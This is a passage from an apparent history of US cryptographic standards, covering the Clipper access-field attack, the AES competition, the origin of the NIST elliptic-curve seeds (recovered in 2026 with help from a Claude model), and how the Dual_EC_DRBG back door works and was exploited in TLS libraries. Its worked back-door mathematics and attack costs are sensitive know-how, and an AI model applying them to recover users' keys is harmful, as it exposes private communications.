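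Blaze's method was to generate random 128-bit strings and feed them to a chip as if they were access fields from another user. The chip decrypted each string with the family key and compared the last 16 bits with the checksum it expected for the current session. It did not know whether the identification number belonged to a real chip or whether the encrypted session key was genuine. A random string therefore passed whenever 16 bits happened to match, which is once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries on average. Each test on a prototype encryption card took about 38 milliseconds, so the expected time was

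65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. The user then sent the false field with his message. The recipient's chip accepted it, but anyone who opened it with the family key would find a meaningless identification number and no usable session key.

Few people would wait 42 minutes to make a telephone call, but some might wait that long to send a sensitive file. A 32-bit checksum would have multiplied the work by 65,536, so the same card would have taken about five years. But the designers had only 16 bits left for a checksum, because the identification number and the encrypted key filled the other 112 bits of the 128-bit field.

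The attack defeated the government's purpose in building the system, which was to guarantee access for wiretaps, but it did not break Skipjack or expose anyone's messages to outsiders. The NSA had kept both the cipher and the format of the access field classified, so independent researchers could not test the field before NIST approved the standard. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a more open inspection would have let the government deal with such problems before they reached the newspapers.

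In July 1994 Vice President Gore promised to work with industry on alternatives for computer networks, including escrow systems with unclassified ciphers that could run in software. The government declassified Skipjack in 1998.

The two disputes damaged NIST's reputation, and its staff could do little about it. Kostyuk and Landau note that the public knew little about the working group's arguments. Cryptographers saw NIST approve an NSA signature method and an NSA cipher against nearly all the advice it received. Few knew that NIST's own experts had argued for RSA, or that NIST had at first rejected key escrow.

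In September 1997, Brian Snow, technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, became co-chair of the working group. The NSA had previously given the position to someone from signals intelligence.

### The law today

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) rewrote the part of NIST's statute that the 1987 Act had added, now 15 U.S.C. 278g-3. When NIST develops security standards and guidelines, it must consult the private sector and other agencies, which include the NSA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. One aim is for NIST's standards to complement those that protect national security systems. NIST must also let the public comment. Congress overhauled FISMA in 2014 but kept the duty to consult the NSA.

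The current statute is firmer than the 1987 Act because NIST no longer decides whether the NSA's advice is "appropriate" before asking for it. But the statute lists the NSA as one of several bodies to consult, and it does not require NIST to follow the NSA's advice or wait for its consent. The NSA's power to delay a standard came from the 1989 memorandum, which the two agencies wrote to carry out the 1987 Act. NIST has since posted a memorandum of understanding with the NSA on its website, among papers from a 2014 review of its procedures. Such an agreement can shape how the agencies work together.

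## The AES competition and the unexplained elliptic-curve seeds

By the mid-1990s DES needed a successor, and the Clipper chip had shown that the public would react badly to a classified NSA cipher. NIST decided to hold an open competition. Miles Smid, who led the work there, describes it in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021). In the same years NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves from the NSA. Neither agency explained where the curves' defining numbers came from, and nobody outside the agencies could work it out until October 2026.

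### An open competition

In January 1997 NIST published draft requirements for the new cipher and asked for comments before it asked for any ciphers. The draft would have allowed a patented cipher on reasonable licence terms. After a public workshop in April, the final call that September insisted on a cipher that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties. It also required keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, trying every 128-bit key would take

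2¹²⁸ ÷ (8.88 × 10¹⁰ per second) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ seconds,

or about 10²⁰ years, so nobody could accuse NIST of leaving room for a brute-force search.

Fifteen candidates met the formal requirements, and their designers presented them at a conference in California in August 1998. The entrants had good reason to attack one another's work. A group that included Biham, Shamir and Schneier circulated an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta, at the conference, which effectively ended its chances. Researchers published attacks on several other candidates over the following months. In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Serpent, Twofish, and Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

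Nobody found a practical attack on any of the five finalists, so NIST had to weigh safety margins against speed. It judged Rijndael's margin adequate and Serpent's high, but Rijndael ran fast on almost everything from smart cards to servers. A cautious user could reasonably have preferred Serpent. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000, published a long report explaining why, and issued the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), FIPS 197, in November 2001.

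### A table that anyone can rebuild

Rijndael also has a substitution table, the part of DES that had attracted the most suspicion, but Daemen and Rijmen published a formula for theirs. It treats each byte as an element of a number system with 256 elements, in which everything except zero has an inverse. The formula replaces the byte with its inverse (zero stays zero), mixes the bits by a fixed linear rule, and XORs the result with the constant 63 in hexadecimal. Zero therefore becomes 63, the first entry in the table, and readers can work out the other 255 entries the same way.

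The inverse is there because it resists differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM and the NSA had kept secret. An attacker trying to predict how a difference will pass through one AES table is right at most once in 64 times, compared with once in four for DES. The rest of the cipher forces any such pattern to pass through at least 25 tables in every four rounds, so its chance of holding for four rounds is at most

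(1/64)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

AES encrypts 128-bit blocks in at least ten rounds. Daemen and Rijmen wrote in their submission that anyone who suspected a trap door in the substitution table could replace it, because the cipher's structure did not depend on that particular table.

### Two problems that NIST did not have to solve

Smid recalls that NIST foresaw two difficulties with the NSA. The first was that the NSA might enter its own cipher. After Clipper, many users would have distrusted an NSA cipher, and NIST would have been relying on a competitor for advice about the other entries. The second was that the NSA might warn NIST that a candidate was weak but refuse, for secrecy reasons, to say why. NIST would then have had to either drop the cipher without explanation, repeating the secrecy of DES, or approve a cipher it had been told was unsafe.

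Neither problem arose, because the NSA did not enter a cipher and raised no secret objection to a finalist. It told NIST that all five finalists were secure enough for unclassified government data, so NIST could choose among them on the public evidence. The NSA's most visible contribution was a published set of hardware simulations comparing how fast the finalists would run on a chip. The competition shows that NIST could use the NSA's help openly. It doesn't show what NIST would have done with a classified warning, which an open process has no obvious way to handle.

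AES has held up. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, reports that researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The attack does not affect any system in use.

### From a seed to a curve

NIST published its revised signature standard, FIPS 186-2, in 2000, after naming the AES finalists but before choosing the winner. The standard adopted ECDSA, an elliptic-curve version of the signature algorithm that the NSA had designed in 1991, and listed curves to use with it. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange's *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) attributes nearly everything in this part of the standard to the NSA: the primes, the curves, the format for sending points, the recommended computations and the signature algorithm. Bernstein designed a rival curve, Curve25519, and has been one of the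 harshest critics of NIST's curves.

The most widely used NIST curves have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

and their names give the size of the prime p in bits: P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. As Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes, the certificates that secure much of the web rely on them. Almost any value of b should give a secure curve, as far as anyone knows, but a designer who knew of a rare weak kind could choose b to get one.

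The standard tried to rule this out by deriving b from a published seed. The designer picks a 160-bit seed and runs it through SHA-1, a hash function with a 160-bit output. For a larger curve, the procedure also hashes the numbers that follow the seed and joins the outputs together. This gives a number c, and b must satisfy

c × b² = −27 (mod p).

About half the time no such b exists, and the designer tries another seed. Otherwise the designer counts the points on the curve, confirms that the total is prime, and runs a few other checks, but most seeds fail at one of these steps.

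Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the P-256 seed, which begins C49D3608, leads to the b in the standard. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, this shows that the designer did not start from a convenient b and invent a seed to match. The technical term for such curves was "verifiably random", but the procedure could not verify that they were random.

A designer can still work forwards, trying seeds until one produces a weak curve. If one curve in 2ᵏ is secretly weak, this takes about 2ᵏ seeds on average, or roughly a million for k = 20. The designer then publishes only the successful seed, and the curve passes every check. The cryptographer Michael Scott made this objection on an internet newsgroup in 1999 and asked why the seeds had not come from the digits of π, which the NSA could not have chosen.

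### Constants that can be checked

Scott was asking for constants with an origin so ordinary that the designer had little freedom to choose them. Cryptographers call these nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. A mainly German group published the Brainpool curves in 2005, with seeds taken from π and e. Curve25519 has no seed and uses the smallest coefficient that passes a published list of tests.

A designer who derives a seed from π still has some choice. They can start at a different digit, use another hash function, or switch to e or the cosine of 1, and each version will look natural afterwards. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), which Bernstein and Lange wrote with several colleagues, treats the seed as evidence offered to the public and estimates how many curves a saboteur could present with evidence the public would accept. For rules like Brainpool's, the estimate was about a million,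 enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million.

So we should judge a constant by how many alternatives the designer could have published with an equally convincing explanation. That number is small for the AES table, and its designers said the table could be replaced anyway. The NSA gave no explanation for its seeds, so it could have chosen them from as many candidates as its computers could test.

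### Suspicion after 2013

Few people outside the field worried about the seeds until the Snowden documents appeared in September 2013 and cast doubt on another set of NSA constants, the points P and Q in Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier wrote that month that he no longer trusted the elliptic-curve constants and believed the NSA had manipulated them through its relationships with industry. Bernstein and Lange started a website that rated the safety of curves and classed the NIST curves as open to manipulation because their seeds were unexplained. This claim was narrower than Schneier's, and it was correct because nobody could then show that the NSA had not searched for particular seeds.

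Bernstein also asked the NSA's Jerry Solinas, who had supplied the seeds. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that Solinas said he had hashed a humorous English message but could no longer remember its wording or the exact procedure. In one version of the story, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob was Bob Reiter, who wrote the code. He did not remember the details either, and they found no archive of the code.

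Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes defended the curves in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2016). They had seen a similar scare in the early 1990s, when supporters of RSA claimed that the NSA was promoting its signature algorithm because the agency had put a back door in it, but no one ever found one.

Koblitz and Menezes's main argument against the sceptics is that the NSA could only have found a weak curve by trying seeds if weak curves were fairly common. If it could test 2⁴⁸ seeds, about one curve in 2⁴⁸ would have to be weak, which for P-256 means some 2²⁰⁸ weak curves. They thought it implausible that the NSA knew of such a large class in 1997 and that nobody outside the agency had discovered it since.

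A weak curve would also have put American secrets at risk, because from 2005 the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to use these curves.

In 2017 Bernstein and Lange gave Koblitz and Menezes a counterexample, a technique that could have used 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed to find a curve in a far smaller class of weak curves. The class was hypothetical, and nobody has found one like it. But nobody could rule the technique out without knowing how the NSA had picked the seeds.

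### The clock

Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda offered $12,288 for the lost phrase, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, called the bounty "a fun challenge", which was much milder than his verdict ten years earlier. For three years, people guessed at the phrase with jokes about Bob and Jerry, but none matched.

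In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's Claude model. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the phrase and that Claude solved the problem in under 30 minutes. Some Anthropic staff had looked for the phrase earlier.

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude guessed that the software had used an ordinary random-number generator from a 1990s programming library, and tested whether pieces of the seeds looked like the generator's successive outputs. Claude noticed that every 32-bit block began with a zero in some of the seeds for a less used family of NIST curves. This would happen by chance once in 5,810 times, but a standard function called lrand48 always produces this pattern because it returns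 only 31 bits.

The generator behind lrand48 keeps a 48-bit number X and updates it at each step:

new X = (25,214,903,917 × X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸.

The generator is useless for making keys, since anyone who learns X can compute every later output and, by running the formula backwards, every earlier one. Each seed for the main NIST curves consists of 20 bytes from 20 successive steps. From those 160 bits, Claude recovered the 48-bit X using lattice reduction, a standard technique, and then stepped back to the start of each run. A programmer starts this generator by supplying a number that fills the top 32 bits of X, while the bottom 16 are set to a fixed value. The supplied numbers were clock readings, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.

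Valsorda wrote his own program to check the answer, and it reproduced the seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists when each run began and which candidate became the published seed:

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Published candidate | Usable candidates passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
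| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

Even with 8,000 candidates for each of the roughly 2²⁶ seconds in 1997 and 1998, this program could have produced only about 2³⁹ seeds in those two years. All five of NIST's seeds are among them, as are five more that the banking industry's standards body published for its own curves. With 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, this cannot be a coincidence.

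### How much room the clock leaves

A clock reading can be faked. The NSA could have run the program with every second of 1997 and 1998 until a weak curve came out. Valsorda allows for this, and also supposes that the agency could have taken any of the first 16 usable candidates in each run. That gives

2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰

possibilities, or about a billion. Bernstein and Lange's technique needed 2⁷⁰, so the discovery rules it out. It also leaves no room for a back door that works only for the holder of a secret, which the designer would have to build into the numbers deliberately.

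The remaining possibility is a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion or so. For P-256 that would be about 2²²⁶ weak curves, and Koblitz and Menezes's argument is stronger against a class that large than against the smaller one they considered. The NSA's behaviour also counts against this possibility. If the agency had faked an innocent clock reading, it would presumably have told someone that the seed came from a clock, but Solinas remembered it coming from a joke.

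A guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that "nobody serious" would worry about the seeds again once somebody found the English phrase. The clock is better evidence than the phrase would have been, because a joke can be reworded and repunctuated in many ways, and a sceptic could have asked how many versions Solinas had tried.

The program passed over 11 usable candidates, including the seven in the banking body's runs, and neither Anthropic nor Valsorda knows why. Valsorda suspects a bug or some undocumented check. But for P-256, the NSA would have been choosing between two curves, which would help it only if about half of all curves were weak. Most of the base points, the fixed points that users multiply to make their public keys, are also unexplained. This matters less because, on a curve with a prime number of points, someone who can solve the underlying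 problem for one base point can solve it for any other.

### The warning of December 2026

Less than seven weeks later, on 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and asked them to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reads the advisory similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and suggests that an AI system has found an attack good enough to threaten the smaller curves.

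If the advisory is right, P-256 has a serious problem, but the seeds are very unlikely to be the cause. The advisory also casts doubt on signatures that use Curve25519, which the NSA did not design. It still accepts P-384, even though the same program produced the seeds for P-256 and P-384 two weeks apart. Curve size explains this pattern better than tampering. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), whose researchers found the weaknesses, did not name the affected algorithms but said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed".

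The news does cast doubt on Koblitz and Menezes's assumption that public researchers would find any large weakness in elliptic curves within a couple of decades, since those researchers now appear to have missed one. The case for the seeds is stronger if it rests on timing, which limits what the NSA could have chosen regardless of the mathematics it knew.

### What the silence cost

Specialists disagree about how much harm the doubt did. Cook writes that suspicion held back adoption of the curves. Anthropic says that most researchers already trusted them. Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns, though he offered the bounty partly because he thought the speculation was damaging confidence in sound cryptography. Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the non-profit that received the prize, says that doubt of this sort "chips away at trust". These views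 are compatible if the doubt worried people who had to rely on others' judgment but not the experts who had studied the curves. After the discovery, Valsorda said that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, although both were about to give way to post-quantum signatures.

AES took NIST nearly five years of conferences, comments and reports. If FIPS 186-2 had included just a few lines naming the generator and giving five clock readings, any reader could have rebuilt the elliptic-curve seeds in 2000. By the time people asked how the seeds were made, the man who had supplied them misremembered the method.

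## How the Dual_EC_DRBG back door works

The clock readings removed most of the suspicion about the NSA's curve seeds. But the NSA also supplied the points P and Q for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST recommended from 2006 to 2014. Anyone who knows a particular number linking the two points can predict the generator's output.

### The algorithm

The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state, which starts from a random seed. On P-256, the smallest of the three curves that the standard allows, it produces each block of output in three steps:

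1. Multiply the point P by s. The x-coordinate of the result is the new state, s' = x(sP).
2. Multiply the point Q by the new state and take the x-coordinate, x(s'Q), which is a number of up to 256 bits.
3. Discard the top 16 bits and output the remaining 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

To produce more output, the generator repeats the steps with s' in place of s. It is slow because it needs two long multiplications for every 30 bytes. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., 2014) describes it as about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the same standard.

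In return, users were supposed to get security based on a well-known hard problem. The standard, NIST (2007), argues that recovering the state s' from an output requires finding the multiplier that turns one known point into another, which is infeasible on P-256. This argument does not cover an attacker who can compute the state after s' directly, without finding s'.

### The secret number d

P-256 has a prime number of points, so every point except zero is a multiple of every other. Some number d therefore satisfies P = dQ, no matter how the designer chose P and Q. A designer who wants to know d can start with P, the curve's standard base point, pick a secret number e, and publish Q = eP. The number d is then the inverse of e, which a computer can calculate almost instantly.

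Suppose for now that the generator outputs the whole x-coordinate. An attacker who sees it can use the curve's equation to rebuild the point R = s'Q, and then multiply by d:

dR = d(s'Q) = s'(dQ) = s'P.

The x-coordinate of s'P is the generator's next state, by step 1. The attacker can now compute every later output, including those the user's device turns into secret keys.

The 19-point toy curve introduced earlier, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, is small enough to do this by hand. The designer publishes Q = (5, 1) and P = 5Q = (9, 16), and keeps d = 5. The user's device has reached state 4. Because 19Q is zero, multiples of Q repeat after 19, and the device computes

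4P = 20Q = Q = (5, 1), so the new state is 5;

5Q = (9, 16), so the output is 9.

The attacker sees only the 9. She puts x = 9 into the equation and gets 9³ + 2 × 9 + 2 = 749, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17, so y must be 1 or 16. She takes the point (9, 16). (In this example it happens to be P as well, which is a coincidence of the small numbers.) She multiplies it by her secret:

5 × (9, 16) = 25Q = 6Q = (16, 13), so the next state is 16;

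16Q = (10, 11), so the next output will be 10.

The device, still in state 5, computes 5P = (16, 13), moves to state 16 and outputs 10, as she predicted. Her choice of y does not matter, because (9, 1) would have led her to (16, 4), which has the same x-coordinate. The toy generator is useless anyway, because it outputs 10 from then on.

### Guessing the missing bits

The real generator discards 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the attacker has to try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities. Only about half are x-coordinates of points on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. For each one, she multiplies the point by d to get a possible next state, computes the output that state would give, and compares it with the next output she has seen. Comparing a complete second block rules out every candidate but the right one.

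This takes very little computation. In December 2013 Aris Adamantiadis published a demonstration using points he had generated himself. Checkoway and colleagues ran his program in 18.5 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, and cut the time to 3.7 seconds with faster arithmetic.

Each additional bit the generator discarded would have doubled the number of guesses the attacker had to make. If it had discarded half of the x-coordinate, she would have needed 2¹²⁸ guesses, and knowing d would not have helped her.

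### The bias

Cryptographers outside government first criticised Dual_EC_DRBG for a different flaw. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was not quite random. *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* (Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, 2006) improved on his result in May.

The bias arises because the curve's points are spread unevenly across the possible output blocks. There are about 2²⁵⁶ points and 2²⁴⁰ possible blocks, so on average 2¹⁶ = 65,536 points lead to each block. The number varies, typically by about 256 in either direction. The generator computes each block from a point, so it produces a block that many points lead to more often than a block that few points lead to. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko generated 1.32 million blocks and found an average of 65,537 points per block, one more than for truly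 random bits.

They turned this into a test by counting the points that lead to a block and guessing that the block came from the generator if there were more than 65,536. By their calculation, this guess is right 50.08 per cent of the time for a single block and 54.9 per cent of the time for the average of 4,000 blocks, which took a PC two and a half hours to analyse. Mui, Tang and Walsh (2025), in *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*, a student project at MIT, estimate that a reliable result needs about a million blocks. At the speed of the 2006 program, that would have taken one PC about 26 days.

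Schoenmakers and Sidorenko were right to call the generator insecure by the usual definition, but distinguishing its output from random bits is much easier than predicting it, and the bias does not reveal a user's keys. Brown and Gjøsteen, in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* (2007), calculated that the best possible test gains an advantage of only about 1 in 641 from each block. They considered this harmless when the output served as keys, but not when a program used it to encrypt messages directly. Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007), also thought the bias too small to make the algorithm unusable.

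The bias did more damage to the case for adopting the generator. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko pointed out that a mathematical proof of security might have been the only reason to prefer such a slow generator, but that the standard offered only an informal argument.

The bias and the back door are independent flaws. The bias exists whichever points the designer chooses, and anyone can detect it without a secret. Mui and colleagues designed a variant that removes the bias but keeps the back door. But one change would have dealt with both. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko noted that their attack would become impractical if the generator output 176 bits at a time instead of 240. The holder of d would then have had to guess 80 missing bits instead of 16, which is 2⁶⁴ times as much work. NIST approved the generator in June 2006 with 240-bit blocks.

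### Shumow and Ferguson's demonstration

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, made the back door public in August 2007, in a short talk at the annual Crypto conference in California. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, describe the mathematics and an experiment. They could not attack the standard's own points because they did not know d, so they chose a random multiplier, used it to make a replacement for Q on P-256, and ran the generator with that. They recovered the generator's internal state from 32 bytes of output, one full block and two bytes of the next.

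They reported that 32 bytes identified the state uniquely in every experiment, which was probably luck. About 2¹⁵ wrong candidates each have a 1 in 2¹⁶ chance of matching two bytes, so on average one false candidate survives in every two attempts. Checkoway and colleagues, who also checked against two bytes, expected one or two candidates to remain and never saw more than three. A few more bytes of output are enough to eliminate the false ones.

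The experiment proved that whoever chose Q could have built in a back door, but not that anyone had, because a Q picked at random looks exactly like one computed from a secret e. Shumow and Ferguson state in capital letters on one slide that they are not accusing NIST of intentionally inserting a back door, and on another they say that they do not know whether the designer knows d.

Brown and Gjøsteen had found the same weakness while working on a security proof. They showed that the points the generator computes, before it discards any bits, are indistinguishable from random ones if two mathematical problems are hard. But this proof, the best security argument for the generator, requires Q to be random, and the standard did not disclose whether it was. They also explained that an adversary who knew d could recover the secret state. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone had already described this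 attack in a patent application.

### Choosing another Q

A designer can prove that they do not know d by deriving Q from a hashed seed, the method the NSA used for the NIST curves. It works much better for Q than for the curves. A designer who tried a billion seeds would still not know the multiplier of any resulting point, so even an unexplained seed would have been reassuring.

Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each instance of the generator. The standard had an appendix on how users could generate their own points by a verifiable method. However, as the web page *The basic back door* (2014) explains, the standard also advised users to keep to the published points to avoid "potentially weak points". It required the published points in any product that needed FIPS 140-2 certification for federal sales, so a vendor that generated its own Q could not get its use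 of the generator certified.

John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, said in December 2013 that as far as NIST knew, nobody had used other points. The network equipment maker Juniper turned out to have done so. A vendor's own Q protects users only if they can see how the vendor made it, because a vendor that starts from a secret e has its own back door.

### The 2007 revision

The standard lets a program mix extra input, such as the time, into the state whenever it requests random numbers. In the original version of June 2006 this could disable the back door by accident. The generator hashed the extra input to a number h and combined it with the state before the update, so that the new state was

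x((s ⊕ h)P).

An attacker who had seen one block from the previous request could compute sP, but that would not help her find (s ⊕ h)P, even if she guessed h correctly.

In March 2007 NIST added an extra state update at the end of each request. The program now set the state to x(sP), which the attacker can compute, before mixing in anything new, so the attacker only has to guess h.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe this revision in *Dual EC* as a repair of the back door. Its official purpose was to prevent someone who stole the current state from reconstructing the most recent output. They argue that NIST could have achieved this more simply by mixing in the new input straight after producing the output and then updating the state. Their technical point is sound, but the revision seems to have mattered little in practice, since none of the attacks Checkoway and colleagues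 carried out depended on it.

### Attacks on real software

An eavesdropper can use the back door only if she can see some of the generator's output. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, reveals some at the start of each connection, when the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, usually with a session identifier of up to 32 bytes. The server also generates a secret key for the connection, often with the same generator. An eavesdropper who recovers the generator's state from the unencrypted bytes can compute the secret key and read the traffic, even if she recorded it long before.

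Checkoway and colleagues tested four software libraries that could run TLS with Dual_EC_DRBG. Two were versions of BSAFE, sold by RSA Security, in which it was the default generator. The others were SChannel, which is part of Windows, and OpenSSL. The team replaced Q in each with a point whose d they knew, recorded connections, and tried to break them on a cluster of 16 processors:

| Library and situation | What the attacker guesses | Longest time needed |
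|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, for 30 possible starting positions | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with an earlier connection recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with one connection only | about 34 bits | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the clock unknown | 16 bits, then 20 bits of extra input | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), clock and process number unknown | 16 bits, then 35 bits of extra input | 83 minutes |

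The times differ so much because of programming choices that would otherwise have been harmless. The C version of BSAFE saved unused random bytes for the next request, so the session identifier and the 28 random bytes formed 60 consecutive bytes, which always contained a complete block and part of another. The attacker did not know where the block began, but had only 30 places to try.

The Java version did not draw its session identifier from the generator. The attacker saw 28 of a block's 30 bytes and had to guess the other two as well as the two that the generator always discards. She also had no second output to compare, so she had to check each guess by calculating the server's key, which took longer.

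SChannel generated its secret key before the 28 public bytes, and the back door predicts only later output, so the attacker could not use those bytes to find that key. The attacker could instead start from the public bytes of an earlier connection or from the session identifier. SChannel replaced the identifier's first four bytes with their remainder after division by 20,000. About 215,000 original values fit any given remainder, and each required another 2¹⁶ guesses. A successful attack was more useful against SChannel because it reused the same key for two hours.

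OpenSSL was the only one of the four that mixed in extra input. It used the time to the microsecond, a counter and the number that the operating system gives each running program. The attacker could find the state quickly but then had to guess these values. Each guess was faster than a guess at missing bits because it required multiplying only P and Q, for which the team had prepared tables. Multiplying either one took about 6 microseconds, against 98 for multiplying a new point by d. If the counter was also unknown and could have reached a thousand or so, the search grew from 83 minutes to about 59 days.

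But probably nobody ran OpenSSL this way. The certified version had passed the government's validation tests even though a bug shut down Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as a program started it. The team had to fix the bug before they could attack the generator.

Most of these attacks would have been cheap for a large agency. Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack on BSAFE or SChannel would cost at most a dollar, and calculated that about 100,000 processors could finish any of them in less than a second. With some types of signature, breaking one connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, so the attacker could impersonate the server afterwards.

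Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, told a conference in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the state in real life. He said nobody had done it yet, but Checkoway and colleagues had published their results the month before.

Their study assumed that the attacker knew d, so it measures how useful the back door was to its owner but provides no evidence of who the owner was. It also suggests that few public websites were exposed. Of the 21.8 million web servers that answered the team's scan, 720 showed the distinctive session identifier of BSAFE for Java. About 2.7 million appeared to use SChannel, but Windows ran Dual_EC_DRBG only if someone selected it. But the scan could not recognise the default form of BSAFE for C, the easiest of the commercial products to attack.

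## How Dual_EC_DRBG was approved and put into products

Dual_EC_DRBG was slow and biased, and whoever chose its points could have a back door. Cryptographers told NIST about the bias and the possible back door before NIST approved the generator in June 2006. Three standards bodies adopted it anyway, and RSA Security made it the default in a widely used product. Much of the evidence for this history comes from emails and committee notes that NIST released after Freedom of Information Act requests and posted on its web page *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016).

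### From a banking committee to ISO

The generator entered the standards system through X9, a committee that writes standards for American banks under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). X9 started a project on random numbers in 1998 and added Dual_EC_DRBG to its draft in 2003. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined that year, recalled in December 2013 that the project made little progress early on and "eventually became mainly a US government effort". In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey wrote that the participants were NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency.

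Academic cryptographers had found most of the weaknesses in the AES candidates, but few could take part in this project. Kostyuk and Landau explain that ANSI charges so much for membership that few universities join, and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits only national standards bodies. Both also charge for copies of their standards, which discourages outsiders from studying them. Kelsey later described the public review of ANSI standards as "not very public".

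Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA started with ANSI and ISO to avoid early scrutiny. The NSA did avoid scrutiny, but its motive is less certain because X9's project was already five years old when the generator was added, and NIST often builds on other bodies' work. Kelsey also says that NIST moved the work into its own publications partly because academic comments were hard to get.

The United States pushed harder at ISO. By the summer of 2003, ISO had nearly finished its own standard for random-number generators, without Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document, saying it lacked depth. It offered a 153-page replacement based on X9's text, while admitting that X9's text still needed work. The replacement included Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing the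 generator in 2005, a year before NIST did.

### NIST's turn

NIST held a public workshop on random numbers in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual_EC_DRBG. In his slides, he claimed that it offered "increased assurance" in return for its slowness. NIST got special permission to post X9's draft online before the workshop and took it down afterwards.

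In December 2005 NIST published its own draft, SP 800-90, and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. Gjøsteen's paper on the bias arrived in March 2006, after the deadline, but NIST still had time to fix the bias. According to Bernstein and colleagues, NIST acted on other late comments, including some that Johnson sent on 31 March, and was still editing the text in May.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was one of seven outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014. He wrote that NIST had accepted the NSA's assertion that the bias did not need fixing. The simplest fix, discarding more bits, would also have made the back door impractical.

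The published standard, SP 800-90, named two authors, Elaine Barker and Kelsey, both from NIST. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, said that co-authors from the NSA appeared only in the acknowledgements, which made it hard for readers to see the agency's part in the work. SP 800-90 did not need the Secretary of Commerce's signature because it was a Special Publication and not a FIPS.

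### Where Q came from

Kelsey was an expert on ciphers and hash functions, not elliptic curves. In an internal draft of the section on choosing a generator, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from Johnson or "one of the NSA guys". Later in the draft he wrote, "I'm really blowing smoke here." NIST was relying on the NSA, which had supplied the algorithm, to tell it whether the algorithm was secure.

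On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied 25 minutes later that P was the curve's standard base point and that Q was, in essence, "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who had kept this private key could compute d, the number needed to use the back door.

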